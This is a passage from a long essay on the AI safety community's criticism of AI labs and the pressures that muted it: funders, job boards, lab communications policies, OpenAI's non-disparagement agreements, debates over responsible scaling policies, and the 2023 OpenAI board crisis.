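In the same discussion, Christiano criticised OpenAI more seriously than he had when answering Hoffman in 2017. He said it had meaningfully accelerated progress in AI, and that this was a significant downside that it had not adequately considered. Many safety-minded employees had argued against particular decisions, and these disagreements were ultimately related to many departures, though not directly to his own. He described an argument common in OpenAI's early days, the "hardware overhang". If researchers develop AI slowly while computers keep improving,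 then once they succeed they can scale it up explosively on existing hardware. Christiano thought the effect was real but did not justify the acceleration, and that people at OpenAI had probably accepted such arguments partly through motivated reasoning. By 2022 he thought it fairly clear that a lab focused on the long-term future would not be releasing improved systems.

He also thought LessWrong significantly overestimated the harm OpenAI had done by speeding up AI development, and that its overconfident estimates made it less effective at influencing the labs.

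In May 2024, after leaving OpenAI, Hilton wrote that his individual points had been true at the time, except for the claims that leaders cared about existential risk and that the disagreements were largely empirical. He was now less sure what the leaders had believed or cared about. In March 2026, he added a warning that OpenAI and its leadership had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". His claims about things he could check from inside, such as the size of the teams, had held up much better than his judgement of the leaders.

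### Whether to oppose the labs at all

In August 2022, on the blog that had replaced Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander addressed the question readers most often asked him about AI safety, which was why the movement did not oppose AI companies as environmentalists oppose oil companies. He wrote that AI safety worked like an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace were both beloved members and went to the same parties, and where Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

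He thought the argument for turning against the labs was "pretty slim", mainly because a shaming campaign would do most harm to the companies most capable of feeling shame. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic slowed down, he argued, the lead would pass to China or to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook to build it in 2044 or China to build it in 2048, and stressed that he had made up the dates. He added that the labs funded good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. The field also needed to recruit AI researchers, and a campaign against the labs might lead them to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

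Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a year reduced humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. If that holds for each of the four years between 2040 and 2044, the delay adds less than four points. Anyone who thinks that OpenAI's greater care adds at least four points should therefore prefer OpenAI in 2040, while someone who thinks it adds only one might prefer Facebook in 2044. The case for sparing OpenAI depends on how much safer it is than Facebook, and public criticism is one way to find out.

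Alexander showed restraint even though he did not think highly of OpenAI's reasoning. He wrote that its creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, and that he still did not fully understand what the founders were thinking. Altman had defended building AI by pointing to dangers such as asteroids. Alexander replied that the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction from AI at 10%, and from an asteroid at 0.0001% per century, which makes AI 100,000 times as dangerous as the asteroids it is supposed to protect against. He then steelmanned Altman's argument by suggesting that it could instead be about engineered plagues or nuclear war.

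He was open to regulation, including rules that the big labs might support because such rules would hold back smaller competitors. But when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was working on it, or that "Maybe the plan is a secret." This is much like the benevolent conspiracy that Salamon had stopped believing in. Each person could be discreet because they believed that somebody better informed was handling the problem.

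Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, challenged this way of thinking in a long essay in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. LessWrong's readers later voted it one of the best posts of that year. She observed that people who expected AI to destroy the world had put great effort into making it safe and surprisingly little into getting anyone to build it more slowly. Many of them dismissed the idea as impossible or extreme. Grace replied that choosing not to build something dangerous is ordinary, and that societies often hold back technologies that someone could profit from, such as human cloning and some kinds of medical research.

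Grace also questioned the assumption that a competitor has to race. In one of her simple models, two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. Putting more effort into capabilities relative to the other player makes winning more likely, but each player also benefits from some of the other's safety work. Whether going faster helps a player depends on inputs that could plausibly vary, such as how bad it would be if the other side won. Grace did not think much of the models as forecasts, but they were enough to show that "someone else will do it anyway" is an incomplete argument.

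Some people feared that slowing AI would betray their friends in the labs. She answered that caution was also in AI researchers' own interest, because they would die in a catastrophe like everyone else. Her essay changed the question from whether OpenAI's people were good to what anyone outside the lab could do, which people could ask without accusing any employee of bad faith.

### Plenty of criticism, few consequences

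Some of the best-known people in the community criticised OpenAI under their own names in these years. In 2021, LessWrong users voted down a request for silence, and by 2022 the harshest replies to an OpenAI employee's defence could rise to the top of the page. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that critics could not find out that others agreed with them, at least for regular readers of the forum.

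The criticism had little visible effect on what the community did. In a later LessWrong argument about these threads, one participant described the site's attitude to OpenAI as "mixed-to-negative". The other replied that what mattered was the community's actions, and pointed out that the most popular answers to Shimi had recommended working at OpenAI and praised its support for Christiano. Both were right, since Vaniver and Pace had serious doubts about the lab but neither proposed withdrawing anything it wanted from the community.

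Commenters asked OpenAI for explanations. One asked Hilton why anybody at the lab believed that its approach to alignment would be enough, since its published plan used the words "we believe" four times without giving reasons. But commenters had no way to penalize OpenAI for ignoring such questions. Boycotts would have done it some harm, but even the person who listed them on the EA Forum would not endorse them.

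Criticism may have had effects that outsiders could not see. Altman and Murati read Hilton's draft, and Christiano believed that a good enough argument would have stopped WebGPT. Employees were also objecting inside the company. OpenAI still built larger models and sold access to them, which critics had objected to most since GPT-3.

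## Money, jobs and the cost of criticism

A few donors paid for most of the independent work on AI safety, and the labs offered many of the field's best-paid jobs. Anyone considering a boycott of OpenAI in 2021 therefore had some reason to worry about their own income. There is plenty of evidence that people feared punishment for speaking out, but much less evidence that anyone punished them. This difference matters because funders and employers could have corrected an unfounded fear.

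### Fear of the funders

The fullest account concerns a paper about existential risk in general rather than any lab. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They mainly criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which judges a catastrophe largely by the technologically advanced future humanity would lose.

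Carla Zoe Cremer described how people had reacted to the drafts in an EA Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. More than 20 people had reviewed the text, which was published as version 28. She and Luke Kemp had picked about half of the reviewers because they were likely to be sceptical. Many reviewers had been fair and helpful. But Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that some people had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. These were often senior scholars, who said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," Cremer added. Other readers thanked the two for "standing in the firing line", or said they had reached the same conclusions but did not want to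 be named.

Several funders replied under the post. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said he was sorry about what had happened and invited people who wanted money for critical work to email him. Another grant-maker wrote that he would not hold such criticism against anyone when deciding what to fund. A third commenter said that whoever had told the authors that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, said it was interested in paying for critiques of popular ideas.

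The pressure Cremer reported came from colleagues who were guessing what funders wanted. A reader called Rubi asked what "tried to prevent" had meant in practice, and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. Cremer answered neither question and replied mostly about the quality of the paper, which Rubi had also attacked. A mistaken guess can still do damage, because a senior scholar who fears losing a grant can talk a junior one out of publishing, and the funder may never hear of it.

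Rubi also argued that funders should stop supporting people who consistently make bad arguments, but did not think this paper justified cutting anyone's funding. Another participant pointed out that it is hard to separate judging the quality of an argument from disagreeing with its conclusions. A grant-maker can therefore turn down a critic in good faith and still be biased.

More funders would help. Suppose a good but unwelcome proposal has a 30% chance of persuading any one funder. With only one funder, it fails 70% of the time, so a rejection is weak evidence that the work is bad. With five who decide independently, all of them reject it only 17% of the time (0.7^5), so a researcher rejected by all five has more reason to look for faults in the work. If the funders defer to one another, however, having five is little better than having one.

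### The anonymous ten

About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, made a broader complaint in *Doing EA Better*, published in January 2023 under the name ConcernedEAs. Some had been worried since 2017. Each had arrived at most of the criticisms independently before learning in private conversation that they were not "the only one". This is direct, though anonymous, testimony that members of the community could share a doubt for years without knowing it.

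They thought the movement was very open to shallow critiques, such as a proposal to rate some charitable programme 12% higher, but remarkably resistant to deep ones, which suggest that the movement is doing something fundamental wrong or criticise its prominent figures. Critics had learned to sound deferential and to ask questions that implied a criticism without stating it.

The authors believed that funders who invited frank criticism meant what they said, but did not think it safe to rely on the invitation. They had seen few deep critiques get funding. They had heard grant-makers publicly dismiss scientific work because the people doing it were not "value-aligned", and wondered what those grant-makers said in private. Since the main grant-makers knew each other well, an applicant who offended one might lose the support of all.

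ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until somebody sent "costly signals" that public criticism was safe. A reassuring comment is easy to write, even for a funder who intends to retaliate. A long, irrevocable grant to a well-known critic would be more convincing.

The weakness of their case was that it had few examples. One reader asked for a single high-quality deep critique that had not received proper consideration. Another asked who, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious personal consequences. The authors answered that there are few examples because fear stops people from publishing. That is true, but there would also be few examples if people had nothing to fear.

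*Doing EA Better* also blamed the EA Forum's voting system, because some users' votes counted 10 or even 16 times as much as others' and the site hid comments with very low scores. A comment with a score of −5 from 15 votes might have 13 ordinary upvotes and two downvotes worth nine points each. But the post itself reached 261 points, so the system did not stop readers from rewarding a long attack on the movement's leaders and funders. Most of the post was written before November 2022, when one of those funders collapsed.

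### The comparison with FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor, and his FTX Future Fund had become a major funder of work on existential risk. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. As with the labs, some people had doubts about him long before those doubts became public.

Earlier in 2022, somebody using a pseudonym entered a contest for criticism of effective altruism with an essay about conflicts of interest. The essay warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. According to *Doing EA Better*, the author hid their name for fear of damaging their career, and the essay won nothing. A related comment gave well-evidenced reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, but readers heavily downvoted it and its author eventually deleted it.

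Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried much earlier. He wrote in comments on the EA Forum that in 2018 people had accused Bankman-Fried of leaving others confused or misled, though it was often unclear whether this was deliberate. Karnofsky put some effort into understanding the complaints, felt vaguely nervous and spoke to a few people privately. He did not think it would be fair to condemn Bankman-Fried publicly on that evidence, and said he had heard nothing nearly as bad as what later came out. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and others had warned Karnofsky and MacAskill about him. Karnofsky could not remember hearing from Mac Aulay and found no sign of it in his email, but he was not certain it hadn't happened.

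Karnofsky did not need Bankman-Fried's money, since he helped run a bigger fund. But he thought it would have looked like "strangely territorial behavior" if one of the field's two major funders had attacked the other without very strong evidence. He also pointed out that nobody was officially responsible for the relationship between FTX and effective altruism. So although he had little to fear, he stayed quiet for reasons that were each sensible, much as a charitable reader might excuse a lab's conduct one incident at a time. In hindsight, he wished he had asked whether the movement needed to distance itself from a man who was becoming so closely associated with it, which he could have asked without proof of misconduct.

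The day after the bankruptcy, a post on the EA Forum called for an independent investigation into whether leading figures had known about the likely fraud. It received 322 points. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, and later said Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud. The investigation covered only Effective Ventures, and it left open the question that matters for the comparison with the labs, which is whether people should have shared their milder doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty.

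After FTX collapsed, MacAskill said he had been wrong to give institutional reforms a low priority. Cremer, posting as CarlaZoeC, did not think he alone was to blame, but found it annoying that he had acknowledged his mistake only after the collapse.

The comparison has limits. Bankman-Fried hid his crime, and better discussion on a forum might not have uncovered it. But critics of OpenAI objected most to things it did openly, since it announced each larger model and sold access to it.

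### Open Philanthropy and the labs

Critics also asked whether Open Philanthropy could judge the labs fairly. They worried mainly about Karnofsky, who had overseen the 2017 grant to OpenAI and sat on OpenAI's board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic and owned shares in both companies. She had pledged to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI equity.

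Karnofsky answered many of these criticisms. He said he often disclosed his marriage at the start of meetings, and that people were wrong to infer from it that he agreed with Anthropic on a given issue. He did not deny that the conflict might affect his views. He thought it fair to say that running a lab like OpenAI posed big risks to the world, but he rejected the idea that the lab had captured him. He described the 2017 grant as a small fraction of OpenAI's funding and never crucial. The grant was small compared with the billions OpenAI later raised from investors, but not compared with the donations to the original nonprofit.

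He also said he was careful about discussing OpenAI in public because careless remarks about important organisations cause drama and waste people's time, and because he was not free to share what he had learned in confidence as a board member or as the husband of a former employee. Keeping such confidences is an ordinary duty and does not imply that anyone threatened him. But it meant that the person Open Philanthropy had sent to watch over OpenAI could tell the community little about what he saw there.

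Karnofsky left for a think tank in April 2024, as Berger (2024) announced in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. Karnofsky said he left partly to end confusion about his role in grants, given his marriage. A reader objected that the conflict of interest was more alarming if he would be influencing national policy, since few people stood to lose more money from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky replied that he could not claim impartiality with or without the shares, and that he had said publicly that the world would pause if it were up to him. He joined Anthropic's staff in early 2025.

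Criticism continued after his departure. In a LessWrong discussion, one person pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, and argued that friendships between senior people at the two organisations were an even bigger problem. A second person thought that Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might embarrass it. This critic wrote that it would never state this as a condition, but that people who failed to take the hint would get less and less money, or none. The same critic thought grantees could safely criticise OpenAI once its relations with Open Philanthropy had broken down, but that criticising Anthropic was still slightly risky, especially for those who said outright that it should stop. A third person described a culture in which people had to check with others before acting, and thought Open Philanthropy had steered too much talent towards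 voluntary safety policies for the labs.

The second critic also listed well-known researchers and organisations that they said could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, but partly corrected the list when questioned. Two of the organisations had mostly been avoiding its money to limit conflicts of interest, and at least one of the researchers could probably have got a grant. Someone else suggested that Open Philanthropy simply had very few staff to assess technical work. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, replied for Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks team that it turned down most proposals, for a wide variety of reasons, and that most guesses he had seen about why it had rejected someone were wrong. A reader pointed out that he had not addressed the limits set by Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give.

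Funders have good reasons not to discuss rejected applicants in public, but this leaves applicants to work out from rumours what is safe to say. Someone who wrongly believes that criticising Anthropic will cost them a grant can only find out they are wrong by criticising it.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* shows how few people are outside this network. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The article discloses that it is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests the labs' models, had a founder and several researchers from frontier labs and had also hired from Coefficient Giving. Paul Christiano, who started the organisation that METR grew out of, had worked at OpenAI and was married to a senior AI adviser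 at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources said people generally handled these ties in good faith. Even so, anyone criticising almost any organisation in the field was likely to be criticising a friend's employer or spouse.

### What lab employees could say

The labs had more direct control over their own staff. In 2026, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published *What just happened?*, a LessWrong post about safety researchers' role in advancing AI. In a comment on the post, a former employee who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 described how the company had managed what its researchers said.

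By this account, staff checked all external communications to protect secrets and avoid bad publicity. If an interview or article might cause controversy, they refused permission, edited the text or gave the researcher media training. The aim was positive attention or none. A researcher who caused controversy would receive a stern email or be called to a meeting, and staff would watch their later statements more closely.

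The team also suggested how researchers should answer questions about existential risk. They were to say, roughly, that such alarmism was unhelpful and came from science fiction, that people were confusing AI with films like *Terminator*, and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design" because expert researchers were building it, and then change the subject to health or climate. It took months of internal argument before the company became less discouraging about acknowledging the risk in public and let its safety team publish more, though the publications still had to be positive in tone.

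The commenter attributed the resistance to middle managers, not DeepMind's leaders. These managers set the communications policy and, by this account, did not understand that AGI might arrive soon or might not be safe by default. Things steadily improved as more safety researchers joined and it became respectable to support their work. The commenter called these memories subjective anecdotes, and one person's recollection several years later can't establish the exact wording of the advice. But the commenter had worked in the department concerned and had little to gain from the story. The commenter did not say much more about DeepMind's distrust of other labs, because the training in caution still ran "too deep".

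If the account is right, DeepMind's public statements were poor evidence of what its researchers believed. An outsider who heard several researchers dismiss existential risk might have concluded that experts were not worried, when those researchers had all received the same advice.

OpenAI had something similar by the time it was selling products. A former employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of their comments were about how a paper would look. Some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. A former researcher also said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018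 to 2023, remembered more freedom to do research with no commercial use, though he suspected such research was harder to do now.

### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

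Employees had little warning. Their equity documents required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, so even a careful reader might not have expected a lifelong ban on criticism. In a second report, Vox described two cases in which the exit documents expired after seven days.

OpenAI's leaders apologised but disagreed with Vox about what they had known. According to Vox, as quoted by the blogger Hasnain, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Yet Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Sam Altman said he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo reported that the leaked documents suggested otherwise, because he and other executives had signed papers that put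 former employees' equity at risk. Altman might have signed without reading closely, but that would mean nobody at the top of the company had been checking how it silenced its critics.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. CNBC (2024), which saw the memo, reported that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would drop them from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from their existing obligations, unless the promise not to disparage was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released "a majority" of them. On LessWrong, some people suspected that OpenAI had not released its best-known safety researchers, who would then not have been free to complain. A commenter who had been in touch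 with many former employees later said they had not heard from anyone the company had not released.

Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell which apparently independent experts had signed one. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff in policy and safety jobs who might have signed. Anyone who was free to speak could say so, so continued silence was some evidence of an agreement. Karnofsky, Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute, which places experts in the US government, all said they had never signed. But Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, whose job included testing OpenAI's models, said that OpenAI had recently released her from an agreement not to criticise it.

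Irving's answer also shows that these agreements leave much of insiders' reticence unexplained. In 2021 he had told the EA Forum that critical insiders felt constrained in what they could say. No such agreement was involved in his own case, though he did work for a competitor.

Hilton had signed the agreement, and said in May 2024 that he had done so only to keep his vested equity. He wrote his 2022 defence of OpenAI's leaders while he still worked there, so the agreement was not the reason for it, but it would have made it costly for him to retract any of that defence sooner than he did.

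Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, but without the threat to equity. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to accusations on LessWrong by acknowledging that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had begun removing them in June, that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to reveal that it existed.

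OpenAI's agreement is the best evidence that anyone put financial pressure on critics. The company put the threat in writing and did not have to carry it out for people to obey. The agreement cannot explain why people kept quiet in 2017, two years before the provision existed, or why people who had never worked at OpenAI kept quiet. But it discouraged many of those who knew the company best from telling outsiders what they had seen. Even after the release, some employees remained under other restrictions. When a group of them made public charges that June, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges surprisingly thin and noted that confidentiality agreements might be the reason.

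### Jobs at the labs

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, listed jobs at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on a board it described as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. Many of the jobs, such as product engineering and IT support, were not in safety. Remmelt Ellen, who helped run a training programme called AI Safety Camp, complained to 80,000 Hours staff in May 2023. They removed one of the listings he flagged because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had.

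Ellen made his objections public early in 2024, in the discussion of his post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He argued that even safety jobs at the labs did harm, since a lab could use its safety work to attract idealistic recruits and reassure politicians. He also thought a respected organisation's recommendation made the labs look good. If 80,000 Hours stopped listing the labs' jobs and said why, he argued, the whole community would learn that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain.

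Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that working at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. The group had argued this at length in an article, and had published anonymous experts' views for and against working on capabilities. In the article, it said people should take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might be a huge force for harm. It also said a leading but careful lab could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, and that employees would gain skills and connections.

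Ellen answered that people who clicked through from the job board might never see the article, and suggested that 80,000 Hours link each lab listing to its advice on avoiding harm. This would have taken very little effort, but it would not have addressed his main objection, because the listing would still have been a public recommendation.

Another participant defended taking the jobs, including those in capabilities, arguing that if a safety-minded applicant turns one down, the lab will hire someone about as skilled who cares less about safety. This may be right for one applicant, but it is a weaker defence of a job board, which influences many applicants and can affect how many good candidates a lab has to choose from.

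In the discussion of Ngo's 2026 post, one commenter thought the community gave more respect to people who had worked at labs than to those who had stayed away. The commenter argued that refusing a lab job earns little credit because outsiders usually can't tell who refused one and who couldn't have got one. Others disagreed, saying that among the people they knew, having worked at a lab, especially on capabilities, badly damaged a person's reputation. One person suggested in reply that each description was accurate for a different circle. On this view, lab work damaged reputations around LessWrong and MIRI but earned respect in the larger professional world of effective altruism, where lab employees had the money and seemed to be the experts.

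Nobody seems to have counted how many people this affects. In another LessWrong discussion that year, a commenter said that more than half of AI safety's talent works at frontier labs. This is an impression, and it weights people by ability, which no survey measures. The commenter worried that the field's sense of how hard alignment is, and how well it is going, would drift towards whatever suited the labs.

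Working at a lab does not always have that effect. Sam Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote under Ngo's post that speeding up one's preferred AI developer was very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world. He warned that staff at AI companies might overstate how much good a job there would do, and advised people to discuss such decisions with someone who doesn't work at one.

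## How criticism of the labs became public, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT's release, politicians and newspapers took an interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and people in the safety community had many more chances to say what they thought of the AI labs. Over the next four years, many of them made in public the kind of criticism Hoffman had heard in private. Some had learned something new about the labs, while others had held the same opinion for years and decided to express it more bluntly.

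### Soares's comments on Altman's plan

In February 2023, Sam Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond", an essay on how OpenAI meant to handle increasingly powerful AI. He had sent a draft to several people, including Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares had welcomed OpenAI warmly in 2015 and admitted six years later that he had left out his pessimism. This time, he published his comments on the draft soon after the essay came out, and followed many of them with a blunter version of what he had meant.

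Some of the blunter versions differ sharply from the original comments. Altman had written that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI, and Soares had commented "+1". In the blunter version, Soares explained that he agreed OpenAI ought to do this, but thought it was probably "on track to get everyone killed". He had also commented "+1" where Altman wrote that humanity should determine its own future. Soares said he had charitably read this as a reference to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Altman could not have guessed that from a "+1", so the charitable reading hid a possible disagreement that he needed to hear about.

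The private comments changed the essay a little. Soares had objected that capabilities research was running far ahead of alignment, and the published version adds that safety progress should increase relative to capabilities progress. He had also asked for detail on a promise that OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. Altman specified only that this meant its plans for continuous deployment. Soares concluded that Altman had reworded sentences so that more people could agree with them, without engaging much with the arguments. He partly blamed himself for stating his disagreements too mildly and mixing them with praise.

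One reader on the EA Forum found it inspiring that Altman had asked for criticism at all, and wished factory farmers would consult animal charities in the same way. Soares had said he could not tell what the promise about changing plans meant, but this reader took it to mean that OpenAI was basically ready to stop deployment and reassess if things went badly. Another commenter was frightened by how blasé Altman seemed.

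None of the blunter comments relied on new information about OpenAI. Soares had the same opinions when he reviewed the draft, and he changed only how he expressed them.

### Critch's defence of OpenAI

Andrew Critch thought the criticism had already gone too far. He had worked at MIRI and co-founded several organisations concerned with existential risk, and he gave humanity only about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he argued that OpenAI had on balance reduced the danger, mainly by releasing useful but visibly fallible products, which let people discuss AI in concrete terms. He also thought OpenAI had behaved much as its announcements had led him to expect.

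Critch worried mainly about incentives. OpenAI was easier to attack than other labs because it had released more products and made more public statements. If critics punished it for that, he argued, they would teach every company to be less forthright.

Counting scandals can also make a secretive lab look better than an open one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each make 20 important decisions a year, five of them bad. The open lab publishes all 20 and the secretive lab publishes four. Critics will find five bad decisions at the open lab and, on average, one at the secretive lab.

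Critch's other example was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Critch had once found LeCun's views on AI thoughtful but thought they had become much worse. He partly blamed safety advocates who had been "incredibly rude" to LeCun between about 2015 and 2020. Critch regretted not objecting at the time and feared that similar treatment would sour Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. It is hard to know whether rudeness changed LeCun's mind. He may simply have disagreed more as the community's claims grew more urgent.

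Critch was harsher on Microsoft. In the same post, he said it had been so reckless that governments should probably ban it from training large models. That spring he had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. But he was judging OpenAI by its public conduct, and outsiders could not see everything the company did. The exit agreements that forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI dated from 2019, so the company was restricting what people could learn about it well before anyone vilified it over ChatGPT.

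### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

Five months later, in October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused much of the AI safety community of lying. Leahy ran Conjecture, a London AI safety company. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they wrote that people had repeatedly told them it would be best if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this was not feasible. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people therefore campaigned for something milder and kept quiet about what they really wanted so that politicians would take them seriously.

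Leahy and Alfour considered "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" to be lying, whatever the motive. They also thought it was bad strategy. When they told politicians and investors that AGI development should stop, the listeners replied that most safety experts disagreed. Leahy and Alfour said many of those experts agreed with them in private. Each person who stayed moderate for tactical reasons made it harder for the next person to be frank, or, in Granovetter's terms, raised that person's threshold.

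Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a lab lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it must have before going further. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, promoted the idea, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. Leahy and Alfour complained that ARC presented RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, and that Dario Amodei had used them to make a moratorium look extreme. "The loudest silence is from Paul Christiano," they wrote. They added that anyone could prove them wrong by stating publicly that a saner world would stop.

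Christiano came close to doing so the same month. In an essay defending RSPs, he wrote that the risk from rapid AI development was very large, that even very good RSPs would not remove it, and that a durable, global and enforced pause would reduce it further. He did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation, because not every company would adopt them and nobody would oversee them properly. But he thought they would make good laws more likely, and would make a pause more likely if a lab could not put its safeguards in place in time. He had recently become a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the company's board. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, thought Conjecture was doing its outreach badly because it attacked proposals he considered sensible, such as RSPs, for not going far enough.

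The most popular reply on the EA Forum objected to the word "lie". Its author said that most people would call this misleading by omission, and that Leahy and Alfour had chosen a loaded term to put their opponents at a disadvantage. The author also denied that campaigning for a second-best policy was dishonest, since somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another participant was annoyed that this had become the top comment, and said that in their experience members of the community often criticised the style of an unpopular argument to avoid dealing with its content.

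In *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour answered some readers who had told him that lies of omission cannot be lies, because otherwise nobody would need to add "of omission". One had argued that if leaving things out were already lying, witnesses would not have to swear to tell "the whole truth".

The minimum wage example shows that the dispute depends on what the public knows. A campaigner for $15 misleads nobody if the public knows that the campaigner would prefer $20. Christiano met that standard once he published his essay. The people Leahy and Alfour had in mind did not meet it if they spoke only about scaling policies, because a politician listening would have concluded that experts saw an acceptable way to continue. But Leahy and Alfour named few of these people and quoted none of their private remarks, so readers could not tell how common the behaviour was.

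Others criticized the policies themselves, which didn't require judging anyone's honesty. Siméon Campos, who worked on AI risk management, thought RSPs lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and would let labs oversell and underdeliver. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, objected to the name "responsible scaling policy" because it implied that there was a responsible way to scale and that a lab would normally keep scaling.

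### The OpenAI board crisis and the departures of 2024

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to join him there. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

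Some insiders had held similar suspicions for at least three years. In her 2025 book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that several people, including Dario Amodei, had complained about Altman to individual directors before Anthropic's future founders left the company. They believed he had already decided on the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting opponents think they still had a say. According to people around them, Dario and Daniela Amodei called his tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". In public, Anthropic's founders described the split as a disagreement about safety, which was true, but the rest of the community could not learn from that description whether Altman could be trusted.

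When the board dismissed Altman, it made its distrust public but gave no example of what he had concealed, so employees had nothing they could check. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, gave examples in a podcast interview that May, six months after Altman had returned to his job. She said, for instance, that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

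Many people concluded from the crisis that Altman was unusually manipulative. A 2024 essay on the EA Forum argued that this missed the point, because the crisis had shown that a company that needs billions of dollars' worth of computing has to satisfy whoever supplies it. In this view, OpenAI's unusual structure had lasted only until it got in the way. If that is right, replacing Altman with somebody more candid would have changed less than his critics hoped. The argument also undermines one of the reasons for Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, which had bought a board seat as a way to influence the lab.

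The departures of 2024 gave outsiders more information about OpenAI. In July 2023, the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, formed to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team in April, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly when it came close to AGI. Days after Leike's resignation, the press revealed the non-disparagement agreements.

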